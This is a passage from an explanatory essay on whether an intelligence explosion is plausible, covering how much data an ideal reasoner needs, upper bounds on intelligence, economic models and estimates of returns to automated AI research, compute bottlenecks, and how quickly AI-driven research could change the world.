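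Neither limit shows how much people have overlooked in the data they already have. If they have overlooked almost everything, a superintelligence might need very few new observations.

### How little data might be enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, defended that possibility in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, people have an average IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to change in brightness, one per second, in what turns out to be a binary message. With many clever people and plenty of time between frames of the message, humanity works out the physics of the senders' world from very little data. The people in the story stand for a superintelligence, and the slow senders stand for us.

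The story is meant to show that even Einstein used evidence far less efficiently than is possible. According to a summary on the LessWrong forum, a huge team that studied a transmission bit by bit could deduce something like Galileo's account of gravity from one or two frames of a picture. Yudkowsky also claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

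The ideal reasoner behind such claims uses Solomonoff induction, named after the same Ray Solomonoff who modelled a community of artificial researchers. It treats every program as a possible source of the observations and gives a program of length *L* bits the weight 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves the weight. It then discards the programs that contradict the observations and predicts with the rest.

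Suppose the observations are 2, 4, 6, 8. A program that counts in twos predicts that the next number is 10. Another program, which calculates 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4), gives the same first four numbers but predicts 34. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the first program's weight.

The best reason to take Yudkowsky's claim seriously is the guarantee that comes with this method. If the true source of the data is a program of *L* bits, the Solomonoff predictor's total surprise is at most about *L* bits more than that of a predictor using the true program, however long the observations continue. For a world whose laws fit into 10,000 bits, the avoidable surprise would therefore be at most about 10,000 bits, while a single uncompressed webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels contains more than 7 million bits.

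But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because it would have to consider every possible program, including those that never stop. Existing language models also fall some way short of it. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 models, with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters, on strings of digits and compared them with a simple standard code. A Solomonoff-style predictor that gave this code a tenth of its weight could never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, the models' worst results were between 4.5 and 128 bits behind. Three of the models later levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, which would fit a predictor that gave the code less weight. These were fairly small models doing an unusual task, so the test is weak evidence about the largest ones.

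The guarantee also doesn't specify when the learning will happen. Two positions of a falling apple show its average speed, but a third is needed to show that the speed is changing, unless something else in the picture reveals this. Over a fall of one metre, the predictions of Newton's theory and general relativity differ by about a billionth of a metre, while a webcam pixel might cover a millimetre. An ideal reasoner could have relativity on its list of hypotheses after three frames, as Yudkowsky says, but the apple's motion would give it no reason to prefer relativity to Newton's theory.

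A summary of Genewein, Franklin and colleagues' *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives nearly the opposite example. It suggests that an AI system with only the concepts available before Newton might struggle to arrive at general relativity without physical tests. Both examples are conjectures that nobody has tested.

### When two hypotheses predict the same data

Sometimes data leave a question open no matter who studies them. Suppose doctors measure a protein in a large number of people and find this pattern:

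| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| High protein | 40 percent | 10 percent |
| Low protein | 10 percent | 40 percent |

One hypothesis is that the protein causes the illness. Half of all people happen to have a high level of it, and 80 percent of them become ill, compared with 20 percent of the others. The second hypothesis is that the illness raises the protein level. Half of all people become ill for some other reason, and 80 percent of them then have a high level, compared with 20 percent of healthy people. Both hypotheses predict exactly the table above.

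By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by

probability of the data under the first ÷ probability of the data under the second.

Here that ratio is 1, whether there are ten records or a million. A superintelligence might start with better odds because it knew more about proteins, but it couldn't learn anything from these records about which hypothesis was right.

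A drug that lowers the protein in everyone would distinguish the two hypotheses. If the protein causes the illness, only 20 percent of people on the drug should become ill. If the illness raises the protein, 50 percent still should. Suppose doctors give the drug to 20 people and 4 become ill. Each healthy person multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each ill person multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Together, the 20 results multiply the odds by 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 47, whereas a million records could not distinguish the hypotheses.

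In real medicine, a clever researcher might avoid the trial by finding old blood samples that show which change came first. Better reasoning would then replace a new experiment, and hospitals and laboratories may hold many overlooked clues of this kind. But this works only if someone has already recorded the decisive fact.

Even someone who knows the laws of a chaotic system perfectly needs more data to predict it further ahead. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. To forecast ten more days with the same accuracy, an observer has to measure the starting state 1,024 times as precisely, which takes ten more bits for each quantity measured. The observer can't get those bits by thinking. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer can still learn useful probabilities for such a system. A superintelligence might therefore know how often a place has storms without knowing whether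 it will have one on a given day next year.

Better reasoning can still greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Twenty yes-or-no experiments can distinguish about a million hypotheses if each one gives a reliable answer and rules out half of the remaining candidates. Poorly chosen experiments might eliminate only one hypothesis at a time. The saving depends on how informative the poorly chosen experiments would have been. In Zenil and colleagues' test with the hidden rules, choosing the most informative digit cut the average number of rounds needed to find the rule from about seven to five. The saving could be much larger in a field where most experiments reveal little, but someone would still have to run the experiments that were needed.

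### Whether intelligence has an upper bound

If even an ideal reasoner depends on its observations, there may be a limit to how intelligent anything can be. Hutter (2012) examined this question in *Can Intelligence Explode?* using AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with planning. It considers every computable world that fits its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. It needs infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. It also has to explore, because it starts without knowing which world it is in.

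Hutter takes intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score, between 0 and 1, is its average performance over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI has the highest possible score. Intelligence in this sense has an upper bound, which seems to make an unlimited explosion impossible.

Tic-tac-toe shows the bound clearly. People can learn its perfect strategy, so thinking a billion times faster gives a player no advantage. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take so much calculation that players could keep improving for a very long time. The real world is far more complex than chess, so Hutter leaves open whether the bound would matter in practice.

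Hutter also shows that a bounded score can be made to look like an explosion. If a chess program's score *I* rises steadily until it reaches 1, the number 1/(1 − *I*) goes to infinity at that point. Hutter thinks the original scale is more natural, since a program that goes from 0.999 to 1 has become only slightly better. But he adds that a tiny advantage might decide the outcome between near-perfect competitors, as a fraction of a second does in a race.

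Nobody knows where people are on this scale. Hutter doubts that we are close to the top and sees no good argument that we should be, but he can't rule it out. If we are far below the top, an intelligence explosion could produce machines much more intelligent than us long before any machine came close to it.

Hutter also separates intelligence from speed. Suppose an AI system thinks a thousand times faster while the world stays the same. The system has more time to consider each observation, which should improve its decisions, but in its own time it waits a thousand times longer for the next one. Hutter suspects that there is a limit to what the system can do with the information it has, though he calls this "much less clear" than the opposite limit, on how much information a slow thinker can use. He argues that if there is an upper bound, agents that have reached it can differ only in their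 speed and the information available to them. Information could then become the main resource for machines at that level.

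## Whether automated AI research can keep speeding itself up

The third assumption is that self-improvement sustains itself. This requires the workforce of artificial researchers to grow fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of the problems. Economists have a standard model of how these two trends interact, and several groups have tried to fit it to AI.

### The condition for acceleration

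The economist Charles Jones wrote the model in 1995 for the economy as a whole. Chan and colleagues use it in this form:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

- *A* is the quality of AI software. If new software needs half as much compute as the old to do the same thing, *A* has doubled.
- *E* is the effective amount of research labour.
- λ (lambda) describes what extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, for example because they duplicate one another's work.
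- β (beta) describes how quickly the problems get harder. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate halves each time *A* doubles. If β is 0, the growth rate doesn't fall at all.

Full automation turns the equation into a loop:

1. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many artificial researchers, so *E* = *kA* for some constant *k*.
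2. Substituting this gives d*A*/d*t* = *cA*^(1 + λ − β), where *c* = *k*^λ.
3. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *cA*^(λ − β).
4. This rate rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, or *r*. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if *r* is exactly 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1. The power in the second step is the growth exponent *p*, so an *r* above 1 also makes growth singular if the equation holds forever. The equation can't hold forever, because physical limits must eventually push *r* below 1. The practical question is how long *r* would stay above 1, if it is above 1 at all.

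### Estimates of the returns to research

Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three fields of AI in their 2025 Epoch AI article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by counting papers in each field, and took the rate of software progress from earlier studies. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

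The estimates of *r* are very uncertain. For language models, the analysis gives a 90 percent chance that *r* lies between 1.07 and 3.21. The 90 percent range is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, so progress in both fields might fade instead of accelerating.

Counting papers also misses work that crosses from one field to another. For example, language models rely on "residual connections", an idea that came largely from computer vision. And Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

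They also tried a method that doesn't count papers. If software improves at a steady rate, *r* equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They used these figures for 2022 to 2025, with the inputs taken from OpenAI:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Continuous growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 3.7 times | 1.3 |
| Staff | 2.3 times | 0.85 |
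| Efficiency of AI software | 3 times | 1.1 |

They guessed that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. With that weighting, research inputs grew at a rate of about 1.15, so *r* is about 1.1/1.15, or 0.96. This is just below the threshold, but every central estimate based on paper counts is above it.

The second method has its own limitation, because it leaves out research done elsewhere that OpenAI learns from. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of inputs and raise *r* by an unknown amount.

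### How soon progress would be ten times as fast

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates across the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If these estimates are right, progress would accelerate quickly. Each doubling of software quality would multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. They start from a recent estimate that software alone doubles the efficiency of training every 4.5 months.

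| Doubling | Length in months | Months since full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 |

After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today, so progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

In the same equation, *A* becomes infinite after about 19 months, which is impossible. The calculation reaches its headline result shortly before then, where the equation is least trustworthy. Ord's generation time matters in practice because new models take time to train, and the third doubling already takes less time than a three-month training run. If each doubling required a new model, and each model took three months, progress would never be more than 1.5 times as fast as it is today. It could go faster only if each new model was more than twice as good as the last,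 or if developers could keep improving a model without retraining it from scratch.

The value of λ is also suspicious. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, and Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They hope that the ratio *r* is more reliable than λ or β alone. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. If both were halved, *r* would be the same, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast.

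The calculation may underestimate early progress because it starts at today's pace, while a company that could suddenly run millions of expert researchers might go much faster from the first day.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden give a broader estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They guess that if such an explosion happens, there is about a 60 percent chance that it compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it compresses more than ten years into the same period. These are years of total progress at recent rates, including the part that came from more compute.

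### Why *r* may be too high or too low

All the estimates come from a period when companies were rapidly adding compute, so it is hard to separate the researchers' contribution from the effect of the extra compute. Some ideas work well only at large scale. The transformer, for instance, greatly improves models trained with a lot of compute but helps small ones much less.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider this problem serious. They cite work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who estimated that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. To show what could follow, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which

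capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*,

where *T* is the compute for training. Suppose *T* stays at 100. Raising *A* from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing. A company that kept buying computers would never notice this ceiling, and would give its researchers credit for gains that depended on the purchases. Automated researchers working with a fixed stock of computers would run straight into it.

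Reality is probably less extreme, but if compute made past discoveries more valuable, *r* would still be lower in a software-driven intelligence explosion than it was historically.

Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, such as reinforcement learning and better tools. They also treat making AI more capable as equivalent to running more copies of it. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that struggled to write coherently, would have little effect on the world. If one brilliant researcher can do what a thousand mediocre ones can't, then gains in ability would increase research output by more than the equation allows.

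This problem starts in the first step of the derivation. If *A* measures how efficiently a finished model runs, then doubling *A* doubles the number of copies. But the existing estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model, and more efficient training gives them a better model, not more copies of the old one. The step then assumes that a system trained with twice the effective compute is worth two of its predecessor. Chan and colleagues call this assumption "potentially questionable", and there is hardly any evidence about it.

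Finally, the equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it predicts that an infinite staff would make infinite progress immediately. Ho and Whitfill argue that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on its first GPT models, could not do this in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others. Phil Trammell has proposed an equation in which the current quality of the software limits what additional research can achieve, but it is harder to fit to data.

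### Whether compute would hold the researchers back

Davidson, one of the main proponents of a software-driven intelligence explosion, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that limited compute was "the strongest objection". How much this limit matters depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments that need compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 2, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads companies to use about 2 percent more compute per researcher. When the elasticity is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and a company short of one can largely replace it with the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, like taxis and taxi drivers, and adding more of one helps little without more of the other.

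Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. They found two very different answers:

- When they measured research compute directly, the elasticity was 2.58, so compute and researchers were good substitutes.
- When they measured the number of experiments the company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

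The answers differ because the price falls on the first measure and rises on the second. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth while the largest training runs become a thousand times bigger. A company can then buy ten times as much compute for the same money, but an experiment at one percent of the largest size costs a hundred times as much. Companies have in fact spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. On the first measure, they were buying more of a substitute as it became cheaper, while on the second they were spending more on something they couldn't do without as its price rose.

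If compute and researchers are substitutes, an explosion still requires *r* above 1. If they are complements, it requires a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier to find. A fixed staff of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

Neither result is strong evidence. The analysis has only 27 data points, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute for most of them. They assumed that every company used one third as much compute for research as for training each year, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, so the second estimate could, in their words, be "badly wrong". Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments and other work outside the final training runs took about 90 percent of OpenAI's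 research and development compute in 2024. The categories may not match exactly, but that is far more than the assumed ratio implies. An error in the ratio could affect the results only if its size changed over time.

The first measure has better data, but there is also reason to doubt it. Taking the size of training runs into account completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute was the right thing to measure.

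More efficient software reduces the compute an experiment needs, but it also makes the largest models better by the same factor, so a company can still run only as many experiments near that scale as before. Learning more from small experiments would help. Developers already do this when they use scaling laws to predict how a large model will perform, and artificial researchers might get much better at it, though nobody has measured how much better.

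Even if compute is a bottleneck, software progress could still speed up greatly. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson uses a formula in which compute and researchers are mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of "God-like" AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the two inputs had equal weight, the same supply would only double the speed.

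Suppose the factor is 30, automated research reaches it immediately, and β is 1. Software would then improve 30-fold in a little over six months, compared with 22 months at the current rate of one doubling every 4.5 months. By then the remaining problems would be 30 times as hard, so progress would have slowed to today's pace and would still be slowing. The loop would not have sustained itself, even though it sped up progress during those six months.

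Davidson has since accepted an argument that the limit in this simple formula is probably higher. The ratio of researchers to compute has varied enormously, and neither input has become a hard bottleneck. He finds the argument less convincing if progress depends on large experiments rather than on compute in general.

Ho and Whitfill consider a case between substitutes and complements, with an elasticity of exactly 1. Adding researchers always helps here, but if only the researchers increase, *r* falls to about a third of its value, which would reduce the central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9 down to roughly 0.4 to 0.6. So the evidence for an *r* above 1 supports an explosion only if researchers can replace experiments fairly easily.

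### Tasks that people still have to do

The derivation also assumes that AI does all of the research. If people still do 5 percent of the work, the speedup is limited to 20-fold, but that limit would rise if AI took over more of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes this with two numbers: how much a 1 percent improvement in technology increases the research that AI can do with a given amount of compute, and how much it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

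If each doubling of the technology halved the share of work that still needed people, that share would fall from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent after three doublings, and the limit on the speedup would rise from 20 times to 160 times. People could also move to the tasks that remained. A hundred researchers who once divided their time among twenty equal tasks could all work on the last one. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show that automation alone would be enough to keep AI research speeding up.

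Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek studied software and hardware research together in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). According to Chan and colleagues, the study found that sufficiently fast automation of both could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

The software and hardware loops can accelerate progress together even when neither could alone. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6 percent and hardware research by 0.5 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in hardware speeds up hardware research by 0.6 percent and software research by 0.5 percent. Each loop would slow down by itself, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if software and hardware both improve by 1 percent, both kinds of research speed up by 1.1 percent, and progress accelerates. Relying on both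 loops takes more time, because the hardware loop has to wait for factories. There is no good data on which tasks will take the longest to automate, or how much research depends on them.

AI may also speed up some parts of the work enormously and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". An observer who saw only the spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion. For example, training a model might consist of two steps that use equal amounts of compute, only one of which AI can improve. Even if AI cuts that step's compute by a factor of a million, the total falls by only about half. Some methods also have little room to improve. If code already uses a chip at 50 percent of its potential, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect the biggest early gains in work whose results take few resources to check, such as making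 finished models run more efficiently, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of models.

### What AI companies have measured

The models describe what would happen after full automation, which hasn't arrived. Companies have meanwhile published some figures about their own research.

Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. How much this speeds up research depends on how much of the research time goes to writing code. If writing code takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI does 80 percent of that work instantly, the project still takes 68 percent as long as before, which is a speedup of less than 1.5 times. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the increase could come from longer code rather than more work done.

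The company's index of automation is a more relevant measure. The share of research and development work that AI did with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. But Naam notes in a September 2026 guest essay for the blog Noahpinion that, according to the same data, AI completed no work fully autonomously. People still chose the goals and stepped in when necessary. The rise is impressive for five months, but the last few percent may be the hardest to automate, and the models of full automation assume that AI does that work too.

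OpenAI's figures show why human help matters. In the first seven months of 2026, its models succeeded without intervention on 86 percent of real research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a two-hour project consisted of eight such tasks and any failure ruined it, the chance of finishing without help would be only 30 percent. This estimate is too pessimistic, because a good agent can notice some of its mistakes and try again, but a person still has to catch the others.

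AI has started to help with decisions as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues report a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at choosing what to do in AI research 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. Chan and colleagues report that an automated system has produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshop standards can be somewhat lower than those of the main conference. They also report that GPT-6 still fails at some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

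These figures mostly show how much AI takes part in research rather than how much faster the research goes. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before does concern speed. But more compute and staff could also have contributed to the speedup, so the estimate doesn't show that the feedback loop was responsible.

### Whether the loop is strong enough now

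Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop directly, before full automation. They ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in human staff, computers or other outside inputs. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of them explain that people have caused a lot of confusion by using "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. A company can automate all of its research and still not achieve self-sustaining acceleration if each discovery is harder than the last.

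The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

- **The return to research.** Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1.
- **The effect of software on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 1 percent improvement in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score.
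- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the percentage by which one more point on the index increases research effort, and there is almost no direct evidence about it.

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. With the first two values, this requires one more point to increase research effort by at least 15 percent. That extra effort would improve the software enough to add about another point, and so on. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to the new model made Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

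To estimate the real effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold even though the staff probably exaggerated their gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

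Naam is more sceptical. He calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". By the reckoning of Cunningham and colleagues, it would need to be less than twice as strong. Much of a gap like this could come from how far one believes the staff. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and putting those into the same formula gives very different results:

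| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop | Increase needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9 percent | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 2 times | 4 percent | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 2 percent | 0.14 | 7.3 times |

The survey covered technical workers in general, not only AI researchers, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. But the lower figures make Naam's range look quite reasonable. A loop with a strength of 0.56 would still matter, because it would eventually turn an outside improvement of one point into 2.3 points. The gains would then stop until something else improved.

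The first of two good replies to Naam is that recent gains may be much steeper than the average. Suppose AI made researchers twice as productive over the first 12 points and doubled their productivity again over the last four. The overall gain is still fourfold, but each of the last four points adds 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the effect grew in roughly this way, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

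The other reply is that the threshold may be lower. One estimate that includes every stage of training puts software progress at tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent from the 9 percent implied by the fourfold gain. But inputs may have grown faster too. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for its own coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

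Cunningham and colleagues use older studies to estimate that one more point on the index is worth about 15 to 30 percent more copies of the same AI. If research were fully automated, the gain to research would depend on the share of the budget spent on artificial researchers. If that share were 100 percent, each point would add 15 to 30 percent, enough to reach the threshold. If experiments took two thirds of the budget, as in Ho and Whitfill's guess about compute, each point would add only 5 to 10 percent, so a company could automate all its researchers and still fall short.

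In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines hardware with better software, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8 percent. Both groups answered before most of the progress described here.

### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

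Researchers studying this question have used much the same limited data, and their work overlaps. Whitfill, for instance, co-wrote the estimates of *r*, the study of compute and the 2026 calculation. The researchers' agreement that the matter is uncertain is therefore more informative than any one of their numbers.

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further modelling. A company could randomly give some teams more compute than others and see which teams made better discoveries, or check how often an idea that works in a small model also works in a large one. Testing at the largest scale would cost as much as training a leading model, which few organisations can afford. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies start with a much cheaper method, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers,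 with twice the compute, and with both. Companies could also publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems, which outsiders currently have to guess.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* is more pessimistic about what experiments can show in the next year or two. Agents that can do only part of the research will have diminishing returns as they soon run out of improvements within their reach. An experiment on such agents would correctly show that the loop fizzles out, but the result might be weak evidence about a system that could do all of the research, which is the case that matters most.

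## Whether more capable AI would change the world suddenly

The last of the four assumptions is that a superintelligence would quickly produce medicines, machines, wealth or weapons. Unless it did, most people would not see a break in history, even if a company had built it within months. The best argument for this assumption begins with research, since that is where new technology comes from.

### A century of progress in a decade

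*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a Forethought paper by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, it imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. In that timeline, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

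Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Technological progress depends largely on how much research people do, and the world's research effort grows by about 4 percent a year.
2. The effort available from AI grows far faster. In early 2025, the compute for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the models' efficiency about tenfold, which together allow 25 times as many copies each year.
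3. Once AI contributes as much research as all human researchers do, total effort will grow at roughly AI's pace.
4. That pace is more than enough for a century of progress in a decade, even though discoveries get harder and researchers duplicate one another's work.

The claim that AI's effort is growing 600 times faster than people's comes from dividing their annual growth rates, 2,400 percent and 4 percent. Doubling times give a fairer comparison. At those rates, AI's effort would double about every 11 weeks and human effort about every 18 years, a ratio of about 80.

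For the fourth step, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over the decade. A rough check gives a similar answer. If progress depends only on the total amount of research, a century of effort growing at 4 percent a year adds up to about 1,260 times this year's effort. To fit that into ten years, effort would have to almost double every year, growing about 850-fold by the end.

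The projections in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* are far above this requirement:

| | Rise in research effort over ten years |
|---|---|
| Needed for a century of progress | At least 600-fold |
| Needed after an allowance for slow experiments and scarce equipment | 10,000-fold |
| Conservative projection, with no software feedback loop and no further growth in training compute | 10 million-fold |
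| Aggressive projection, with a software feedback loop | 100 trillion-fold |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the conservative figure as ten billion, but the growth rates behind it multiply to ten million.)

The margin is so large that the conclusion could hold even if most of the numbers were badly wrong. An error in the second row would matter much more. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for experiments and equipment by requiring ten times as much thinking. This assumes that extra thinking can always make up for slow experiments, but some experiments may take a year no matter how much thinking is done.

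### Experiments, factories and rules

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with nine years of analysis and design and one year of tests on patients. If AI makes the analysis and design instantaneous but the tests still take a year, development is only ten times faster. Even an AI a thousand times better at design could not shorten it further. Real drugs usually spend several years in trials, so the speedup would be smaller.

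A larger speedup requires shortening the slow part. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could do this by reusing old data, replacing some experiments with simulations, and putting the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing the most informative experiments. If better design halved the year of tests in the example, the whole process would be 20 times faster than before. This is plausible for materials or chemistry, where simulations are often good, but less plausible for the long-term side effects of a drug, which doctors discover by waiting.

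A slow step can delay change without making it gradual. If hospitals could test a thousand drugs at once, a one-year trial would delay them all by a year, and then they might all arrive together. Limited capacity is a better reason than delay to expect gradual change. If hospitals had enough volunteers and staff for only fifty trials a year, about fifty drugs would finish testing each year, however many the AI had designed.

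MacAskill and Moorhouse expect productive capacity to grow very quickly once robots can mine, build factories and assemble more robots, because a shortage of workers would no longer limit production. Judging by how fast existing factories make things, they think output could double every few years or even every few months. How sudden this would be depends on the number of capable robots at the start. Starting from 10,000, the number would reach ten billion in twenty years if it doubled every year, or in five years if it doubled every three months. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a relatively gradual start because people would have to help build the first robots. They compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person.

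Following rules also takes time. In 2020, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company had announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this was partly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. A month's delay matters little in a ten-year development process, but if everything else went ten times faster, it would matter as much as a ten-month delay does now. Governments can change their rules in an emergency, but deciding to do so also takes time.

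These delays would hold back some kinds of change much more than others. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but that a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, deliver and administer each dose of vaccine. The worst effects of a superintelligence could therefore be sudden even if its benefits were not.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also respond to the problem of bottlenecks by arguing that the overall rate of progress is an average over many fields, so the slowest fields don't set it. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology might advance so far that overall progress amounted to a century's worth, even with none in medicine. AI's mathematical results of 2026 make such uneven progress easier to believe. But the average depends on how much weight each field gets. A decade that brought a century's worth of progress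 in mathematics and no new medicines would revolutionize mathematicians' work but might change little for cancer patients.

### How economists would recognise a singularity

When economists measure growth, they weight each improvement by how much people spend on it. Suppose half of all work goes into things AI can make and the other half into care that only people can provide. If AI takes over the first half completely, the workers it replaces can move into care. People then have as many AI-made things as they like, but only twice as much care as before. For growth to keep accelerating, machines would have to replace human workers in providing nearly everything people want.

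Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, devised a set of tests for this idea. He set the threshold for a singularity in the historical sense at economic growth of 20 percent a year, which would double output in less than four years. He reasoned that as machines replaced workers, productivity would rise faster and faster, and the share of all income going to the owners of machines and software would approach 100 percent.

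The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now publishes regular updates of these tests. The table combines Nordhaus's results with the 1 July 2026 ratings from the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can easily replace workers | Unclear | Left out, because it is hard to measure |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No | Neutral |
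| Owners of capital get a rising share of income | Yes, but slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | Left out, because the ratio might fall instead |
| Computers and software become a larger share of capital | Yes, but slowly | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Official statistics miss a growing amount of productivity | No | Left out, because it is hard to measure |

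Despite the two positive results, Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. At the rates he observed, those shares would take a century or more to reach the levels that go with 20 percent growth.

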